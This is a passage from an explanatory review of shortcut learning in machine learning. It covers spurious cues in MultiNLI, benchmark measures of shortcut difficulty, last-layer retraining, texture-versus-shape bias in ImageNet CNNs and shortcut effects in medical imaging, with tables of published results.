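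### Words that go with an answer

In language inference, a program reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses in MultiNLI, a standard dataset for this task, and often used negation when asked for a contradiction.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, used a language model to propose surface patterns, wrote a short program to detect each one, and ran the programs on a balanced sample of 5,000 examples. They kept ten patterns whose link to a label also held on separate data. Unusually, they report both how common the label is among examples with the pattern and how common the pattern is among examples with the label. The table lists three of these patterns alongside the earlier cues. For the language cues, the magnitudes assume that the other two labels are equally common when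 the cue is present. The shares in the last column are calculated from the published figures.

| Cue and label | Label, given the cue | Cue, given the label | Odds ratio | Magnitude | Examples with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass, cow (planted) | 95% | 95% | 361 | 0.83 | 50% |
| Watermark, cow | 90% | 7% | 9.6 | 0.51 | 4% |
| Philips scanner, pneumothorax | 0.6% | 88% | 7.6 | 0.0007 | 50% |
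| Chest drain, pneumothorax | 14% | 63% | 2.1 | 0.005 | 48% |
| Negation in hypothesis, contradiction | 53% | 32% | 2.9 | 0.08 | 20% |
| More than two shared words, entailment | 39% | 89% | 3.5 | 0.007 | 76% |
| "Always" or "every" in premise, "never" or "no" in hypothesis, contradiction | 83% | 1% | 10 | 0.61 | 0.4% |

No natural cue comes close to the planted grass in both strength and frequency. The common ones are weak, and the only strong one appears in about 20 of the 5,000 examples. Neither of the two language models that Ravuru and Srivastava tested relied on it, even though it had the highest odds ratio of the ten patterns.

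Shared words show why Kuang and colleagues measure each value of a cue separately. The chance of entailment rises only from 33% to 39% when two sentences share more than two words, but it falls to about 16% when they share two or fewer.

All these measures depend on someone first deciding which cues are spurious. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill et al., 2021) argues that for complex language tasks, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, because context can always reverse what a word suggests. For example, "amazing" may appear in a sarcastic review. By that standard, a dataset is unbiased only if no individual word correlates with the label, which is unlikely in any natural collection of text.

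Ravuru and Srivastava use a narrower definition of a shortcut. In film reviews, they found sentiment words that predicted the label correctly more than 80% of the time on average, but they regard these correlations as legitimate because such words express the sentiment that the task measures. Both positions are defensible, but they lead to very different counts. Shortcuts in language have nearly complete coverage and are heavily redundant if every word that correlates with a label counts as one, but they are much sparser if only words like "never" in a hypothesis count.

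### Do the benchmarks measure shortcuts?

Bell and colleagues also examined the gap between benchmarks and natural data, and found that the remedies that work often differ from one benchmark to another. The method that ranked first on Waterbirds ranked second to last on NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in different contexts.

They propose three tests for a benchmark. Ordinary training should do worse on some groups than on others. Different remedies should get different scores. And the benchmark should rank remedies much as other benchmarks do when shortcuts make those tasks similarly difficult. To measure that difficulty, they train one model normally and another with extra weight on small groups, then compare the probabilities that the two assign to the correct labels in the worst group:

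K = log(probability under the reweighted model / probability under the ordinary model).

K reflects how easily the model learns the cue and the label, not only how often they occur together. On Waterbirds, adding noise to the background lowered K, and adding noise to the bird raised it.

| Dataset | K | Spread of group accuracies under ordinary training (standard deviation, points) |
|---|---|---|
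| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.5 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 1.00 | 19.4 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 |
| NICO++ | −0.47 | 11.1 |

ImageNetBG, which tests reliance on backgrounds, failed all three tests. MultiNLI failed the test of agreement with similar benchmarks, but that result is unreliable because MultiNLI's K comes from a language model, while most of the benchmarks in the comparison use an image network. Bell and colleagues say that K can't be compared between the two kinds of model.

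CheXpert has about the same K as Waterbirds, which is evidence that natural correlations can be strong enough to matter. But giving extra weight to small groups can also correct for rare labels, and many diseases are rare in X-ray collections, so a high K may partly reflect class imbalance. Computing K also requires group labels, so K, like prevalence, can't be used to detect a cue that nobody has annotated.

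Bell and colleagues suggest choosing a remedy by finding the benchmark whose K is closest to that of the new dataset. This method gave the best result, or tied for it, on five of eight datasets, usually by a point or two at most. On MetaShift, a set of indoor and outdoor photographs of cats and dogs, the remedy chosen this way did nearly eight points worse than the one with the best average over the valid benchmarks.

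K was low for Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world. Image models are known to do worse on objects from non-Western regions, but the correlation between region and object probably explains little of that gap, so a remedy designed for shortcuts may not be the right one.

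## Is the harder feature suppressed in networks trained on natural data?

Most measured natural shortcuts are weak or rare, so they should leave most of the gradient for the core feature. Yet networks trained on natural data do badly on examples where the shortcut fails. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a network that misclassifies a cow on sand never learned to recognise cows, or recognises the cow but gives more weight to the sand.

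### Refitting the last layer

A network's last layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers produce. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks in the ordinary way, then replaced the last layer with one fitted on a small balanced dataset. They built this dataset from held-out examples by keeping every example of the rarest combination of label and shortcut and randomly cutting the other combinations to the same size. They repeated the fit ten times with different random selections and averaged the weights. The earlier layers stayed fixed, so any improvement had to come from information already in the network's final features.

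The experiments used Waterbirds, CelebA (with gender as the shortcut for hair colour), MultiNLI (with negation as the shortcut) and CivilComments. In CivilComments, the network labels online comments as toxic or not, and mentions of groups such as women or Muslims correlate with toxicity.

| Dataset | Correlation | Worst-group accuracy, before → after | Average accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
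| Waterbirds | planted | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA | natural | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | natural | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| CivilComments | natural | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

On three of the four datasets, the refitted networks roughly matched or beat group DRO, a method that trains the whole network with extra weight on whichever group has the highest loss. On the fourth, MultiNLI, group DRO was three points better. So the core features were decodable, including on the three datasets where nobody planted the correlation. This fits Qiu and colleagues' finding that separate neurons respond to the bird and the background, since a new last layer can then use the bird neurons and ignore the background ones.

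### Compared with what?

To tell whether a shortcut did damage, researchers need to compare the network with a second one trained on the same data without the shortcut, because high accuracy after refitting doesn't rule damage out. They can train that second network when the correlation is planted. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird type in 50%, 95% or 100% of images, then tested them on birds against a plain grey background. Worst-group accuracy was 94.7%, 93.7% and 94.0% respectively, so the network trained without counterexamples recognised the birds almost as well as the one trained on balanced data.

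Nobody can produce a copy of CelebA in which hair colour and gender are unrelated but everything else is the same. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) approximates that test by comparing ordinary training with methods that give extra weight to rare groups or rare classes. If a natural correlation had suppressed the core feature, reducing the correlation's influence during training should have produced better features. On Waterbirds, ordinary training scored 68.8% on the worst group and group DRO scored 90.6%. After refitting, ordinary training scored 91.1% and group DRO about 90%. Across six datasets, including satellite images and chest X-rays, no method's features beat those from ordinary training by more than one or two points.

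Reweighting loses its effect once a large network fits every training example, so this comparison could miss some suppression. Stopping some of the reweighted runs early, before worst-group accuracy fell, gave similar refitted scores. The length of ordinary training also made little difference, which is some evidence against a long delay in learning the core feature.

Pretraining is a more serious complication, because the image networks had already learned from ImageNet. A ResNet-50 that had never trained on Waterbirds scored 88.2% after refitting, and training on Waterbirds raised this only to 92.9%. A larger network, pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet whose classes include many of the same birds, went from 94.0% to 94.3%. The bird was no less decodable after training than before, so it was not suppressed by that measure, but the networks had little left to learn about it. Networks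 that started from random weights did much worse on Waterbirds and on the satellite images.

Pretraining isn't always necessary for the harder feature to stay decodable. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on stacked images with a planted digit as the shortcut. When the digit agreed with the label 95% or 99% of the time, the harder half of the image was almost as decodable as if the network had trained on that half alone. The harder feature was difficult to recover only when the digit always agreed with the label and the other half was a hard-to-classify photograph, in line with the earlier results on retraining under a perfect cue.

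### Why 47% on blond men need not mean suppression

The gradient sum for the thousand photographs can also be used to estimate how much suppression to expect in CelebA. Blond women make up 14% of the images, other women 44%, blond men 1% and other men 41%. A network that has learned only the overall rate predicts a 15% chance of blond hair for every image. One that has learned gender predicts 24% for women and 2.4% for men. If hair colour is a perfect cue, learning gender first reduces the average pull towards learning hair colour from 0.255 to 0.232 per image, or about 9%, whereas the planted grass removed 81%.

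Gender should therefore hardly slow the learning of hair colour, but it can still have a large effect on the answer. For a man, the odds are about 41 to 1 against being blond, so a network that has learned this rate needs very clear evidence before it answers "blond". The balanced dataset removes those odds and raises the share of blond people from 15% to half. Part of the jump from 46.9% to 88.3% is probably a change in how much evidence the classifier requires. That change also lowers average accuracy by four points on data where blond men are rare.

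### When refitting falls short

If refitting the last layer doesn't help, either the original layer already weighted the features well or the network doesn't represent the core feature. Izmailov and colleagues found that refitting often did little for networks that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, where drains are the shortcut, and they favour the first explanation. The drain counts in the previous section suggest a weak correlation, which would support that view, but the refitting result fits either explanation.

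A core feature may also be present in the network but missing from its last-layer features. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, found that networks sometimes discard key attributes before the last layer. Fitting a new classifier to selected features from all layers significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks. A low score after refitting only the last layer can therefore overstate how much information the network as a whole has lost.

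*Freeze then Train* (2022) gives a theoretical reason to expect uneven results. In its model, the core feature and the shortcut each have a noisy relationship with the label. Ordinary training is guaranteed to leave the core feature recoverable only when its relationship is less noisy than the shortcut's. This condition is easy to meet with clean photographs of birds and backgrounds that match the label 95% of the time, but it may fail for a medical diagnosis that experts often get wrong.

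Later results on text are mixed. Ravuru and Srivastava refitted the last layer of BERT and RoBERTa, two fairly small language models, on balanced groups that their programs had defined without human labels. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. Retraining all the layers on the same groups gave 67.0% and 71.8%, so the features the models had already learned were evidently good enough. On MultiNLI, refitting BERT's last layer lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points without a compensating gain in robustness. A method that retrained all of BERT raised accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% on HANS, a test set in which shared words are a misleading guide to entailment.

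Here, a natural shortcut seems to have affected the features themselves. Another possible explanation is that Ravuru and Srivastava drew their balanced groups from the training set, since Kirichenko and colleagues had found that refitting works better on held-out data. But refitting worked well on CivilComments, where the balanced groups also came from the training set.

### Cats with elephant skin

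Texture in ImageNet is probably the best-known natural example of networks relying on an easy cue instead of a harder one. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used an image-editing network to make pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another. A standard ResNet-50 classified a cat with elephant skin as an Indian elephant, with 63.9% confidence. Across many such images, people usually classified by shape, while convolutional networks (CNNs) such as ResNet-50 usually classified by texture.

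Images that combine a cat's outline with elephant skin measure whether a network favors shape or texture. Suppose the outline adds 2 to the score for "cat" and the skin adds 3 to the score for "elephant". The network answers "elephant", although it would have answered "cat" if the outline had contained no misleading texture. The result shows that texture contributed more than shape when the two conflicted, but it doesn't show that the network failed to learn shape.

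The usual score, called shape bias, also doesn't show how well a network recognises either cue. It is the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network with 8% accuracy on shape and 2% on texture gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. When they let ImageNet-trained CNNs choose from all thousand classes, the networks' answers matched the shape in 4% of the conflict images, the texture in 21%, and neither in the other three-quarters.

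People had trouble with these images too, and often disagreed about which texture was present. Kim and colleagues therefore made cleaner images that contain only shape or only texture, from classes where that cue is distinctive. CNNs recognised 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures. Texture leads by 17 points in both tests, but the ratio of texture to shape falls from about 5 to 1 to about 1.4 to 1 with the cleaner images. The two tests use different classes, however. The cleaner images also show directly that networks trained on ordinary photographs can recognise many objects by shape alone.

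The older paper has stronger evidence than the elephant-skinned cat. Geirhos and colleagues retrained the same architecture on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which the textures no longer indicate the label, and the network learned to rely on shape. This is close to the missing comparison for natural data, because it removes a natural cue and leaves the harder one. Kirichenko and colleagues later compared retraining the whole network with refitting only the last layer of an ordinary one:

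| Images used for retraining or refitting | Shape bias, whole network retrained | Shape bias, last layer refitted |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary ImageNet network) | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 81.4% | 34.0% |
| ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet together | 34.7% | 30.6% |

Refitting on stylised images produced about a fifth as much change as full retraining. The ordinary network had evidently learned something about shape, but much less than the architecture could learn when texture was uninformative. This is better evidence of natural suppression than the conflict images. The last row limits this evidence, because retraining the whole network achieved little more than refitting when half the images kept their textures. The comparison also still relies on a measure of preference, and style transfer changes more than a photograph's texture.

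Texture is useful evidence about the label as well as a shortcut. The network trained only on stylised images scored 60.3% on ordinary ImageNet, down from 76.0%. Backgrounds are often useful evidence too.

### Taking one cue away

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) avoided conflicts between cues by weakening one cue at a time and measuring how much accuracy remained. They cut images into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt the overall outline, or used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt the shape of the parts as well. They smoothed away fine texture with a filter that preserves edges, and removed colour by converting images to greyscale. The table gives the share of original accuracy that remained on 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 broad categories.

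| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |

By this test, the basic ResNet-50 relies mostly on local shape, and a better training recipe removes much of that dependence without changing the architecture. Across ImageNet's thousand classes, an average of 24% of accuracy remained after the fine shuffle and 62% after smoothing, and 88% of the classes depended more on local shape than on texture.

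Natural correlations gave different results in other fields. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, except on a set of chest X-rays that has none. Some, such as those trained on tissue slides and blood cells, also needed texture, while those trained on retina and skin images needed it little. Networks trained on aerial and satellite images lost much more accuracy when the filter removed texture, which makes sense for classes such as farmland and housing. Texture is arguably the core feature of a field of crops, so relying heavily on it there is not shortcut learning. With ImageNet pretraining, the satellite networks' losses from removing texture or colour shrank by up to 20%, and their losses from shuffling grew by up to 7%.

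However, shuffling an image may simply do more damage than smoothing it. Burgert and colleagues checked one source of damage by drawing the grid lines on unshuffled images. With an 8 × 8 grid, the lines alone reduced the basic ResNet-50 to 54% of its original accuracy, while shuffling reduced it to 7%. The lines therefore explain a lot of the effect, but not all of it.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to compare equal amounts of damage. They described each image with a fixed set of handcrafted measurements and computed J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. Their index of damage is

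1 − J(altered images) / J(original images).

They then blurred images to weaken texture and warped them to weaken shape. At similar values of the index, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping. This contradicts the conclusion of Burgert and colleagues and agrees with the older one.

The reversal isn't decisive, because Jiang and colleagues changed the alterations as well as the scale. They replaced shuffling with warping, which leaves no hard edges between pieces, and the edge-preserving filter with ordinary blur. Burgert and colleagues found that ordinary blur kept about 66% of the shape score while the edge-preserving filter kept 80%, so some of the loss under blur may come from damaged shape. The index may also be unreliable, because it fits a space of up to 512 dimensions to just 800 images. With so many dimensions, it could partly reflect how far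 an image has moved instead of how much information about its category has been lost.

Whether CNNs seem to rely more on shape or on texture thus still depends on how researchers damage each cue. The claim that they can't use shape is much easier to reject, because both removal studies found that networks use it to some degree. People identified 76% as many photographs after the fine shuffle as before it, so using local shape isn't peculiar to networks.

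### Removing a phrase from a sentence

Text allows a more precise edit. Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model remove a suspected cue from an example without changing its correct label. For example, an edit could express the same contradiction without "never". They then measured how much the edit changed the probability that BERT or RoBERTa gave to the label associated with the cue. BERT used nine of the ten patterns they had found in MultiNLI, and RoBERTa used six. Three patterns associated with contradiction affected BERT consistently but had no clear effect on RoBERTa, although both models were trained on the same data.

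A model therefore won't necessarily use a correlation in its training data, and pretraining can determine whether it does. More capable models aren't always more robust, however. RoBERTa scored 74.5% on HANS, far better than BERT, but before refitting it did about three points worse than BERT on the worst group in CivilComments.

When several patterns occurred together, the edits removed all of them, so the measured effects are upper limits for each pattern alone. The experiment also kept every pattern at its natural frequency in training, so it can't show how a language model's reliance on a cue would change if, say, 5% or 50% of the fine-tuning examples contained it. Testing that requires controlled variation, which researchers have tried with medical images.

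### Thick digits and chest X-rays

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, varied the strength of three correlations. In an artificial dataset, networks had to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with stroke thickness as the shortcut. In CheXpert X-rays, they had to detect fluid around the lungs, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. In eye scans, they had to find drusen, small deposits under the retina, with a planted image filter as the shortcut. Sex is a natural cue in X-rays, but the researchers resampled its correlation with the diagnosis by selecting images so that the two agreed at a chosen rate.

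Their main experiments used an agreement rate of 95%. The table gives the AUC as a percentage, where 50 is chance. "Reversed" means the shortcut pointed to the wrong answer in 95% of the test images. Rebalancing repeats the rarer combinations of label and shortcut during training.

| Task | Ordinary training, balanced test | Ordinary training, reversed test | Rebalanced training, balanced test | Rebalanced training, reversed test |
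|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 95 | 88 | 97 | 97 |
| Chest X-rays | 79 | 46 | 88 | 84 |
| Eye scans | 92 | 74 | 96 | 90 |

The X-ray network did slightly worse than chance on the reversed test, so it relied heavily on sex. It had also learned less about the disease. The network compressed each X-ray into two numbers for the diagnosis and two for sex. A simple classifier given only the two diagnostic numbers recovered the patient's sex 85% of the time but the diagnosis only 68% of the time. The figures were 67% for sex and 76% for the diagnosis with rebalancing, and 52% and 80% with MINE, a method that penalises shared information between the two pairs of numbers.

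This is reduced decodability in real medical images, and it contrasts with the finding that ordinary training produces features as good as those from reweighting. However, the networks are very different. Those in the refitting studies had hundreds or thousands of final features and were usually pretrained. The X-ray network was trained from scratch and had only two numbers to store the diagnosis, so any information about sex took up space that could have held information about the disease. The result supports suppression when a strong correlation is created by resampling and capacity is tightly limited. It is weak evidence about X-ray networks trained without resampling.

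Müller and Berens then varied the conditional prevalence, which is the chance of the positive label when the shortcut is present. With balanced labels, this equals the agreement rate p. They measured how much each remedy improved on ordinary training when the shortcut was reversed. On the digits, no remedy helped substantially at prevalences up to 85%. Most gained about 5 to 10 points at 95%, and the best gained 25 to 30 at 98%. On the eye scans, gains appeared at around 90–93% and reached 40 to 50 points at 98%. Results on the X-rays were less regular. Several remedies already helped at 70–85%, and one that helped at lower prevalences made results worse above 90%.

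The log-odds may explain why the X-rays differed. A shortcut starts to outweigh the core feature when it becomes more reliable than the network's recognition of that feature. With the best methods, a simple classifier recovered the digit group 93% of the time, drusen 94% and lung fluid only 80%. Those figures are close to the agreement rates at which the remedies began to help. Three tasks can't establish a rule, but the comparison implies that no single value of p separates safe correlations from harmful ones. An 80% correlation, for example, may do harm only when the diagnosis is hard.

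### Barely better than a coin toss

Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2023), in *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues*, tested much weaker correlations. They put a coloured square at the edge of every training image and varied how often its colour matched the label, from 52% to 80%. The images came from nine two-class tasks built from ImageNet and from a skin-cancer dataset.

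Even at agreement rates of 52–60%, the squares affected the networks' answers. As the rate rose, performance steadily improved on test images where the colours kept their meaning and fell where they didn't. But performance hardly depended on the rate when the test images had no squares, or squares in new colours, so the networks had learned the objects and also used the squares. On the ImageNet tasks, performance changed about nine times as steeply with the agreement rate when the squares were misleading as when there were none.

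The earlier formulas explain both findings. The weight a shortcut should get is its log-odds, which grow roughly in proportion to the distance of p from 50%. The shortcut reduces the core feature's gradient by a fraction 1 − 4p(1 − p), or (2p − 1)², which grows with the square of that distance.

| Agreement rate p | Log-odds of the shortcut | Gradient lost to the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.08 | 0.2% |
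| 60% | 0.41 | 4% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 36% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 81% |

A weak correlation can therefore change what a network uses while barely affecting what it learns. Bissoto and colleagues call low levels of bias the most problematic, because nobody can annotate every faint correlation in a dataset. A single correlation with a log-odds of 0.08 will change the answer only in very close cases, but many independent ones could have a larger effect because their log-odds add. The experiment used one planted correlation at a time, so it doesn't test this.

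They also compared these results with an earlier experiment on natural cues in skin photographs, such as rulers, ink marks, hair and dark corners. That experiment split the photographs so that the cues' associations with cancer were stronger in the training set and misleading in the test set. Test performance again fell as the split became more extreme, including at the milder settings, and again stayed stable on two outside collections where the cues had different associations. But the mildest setting was a random split, which keeps the natural correlations the same in training and test photographs. Relying on a ruler would not hurt a network's test performance there, so the experiment measures the harm from amplified correlations but doesn't show how much harm they do at their natural strength.
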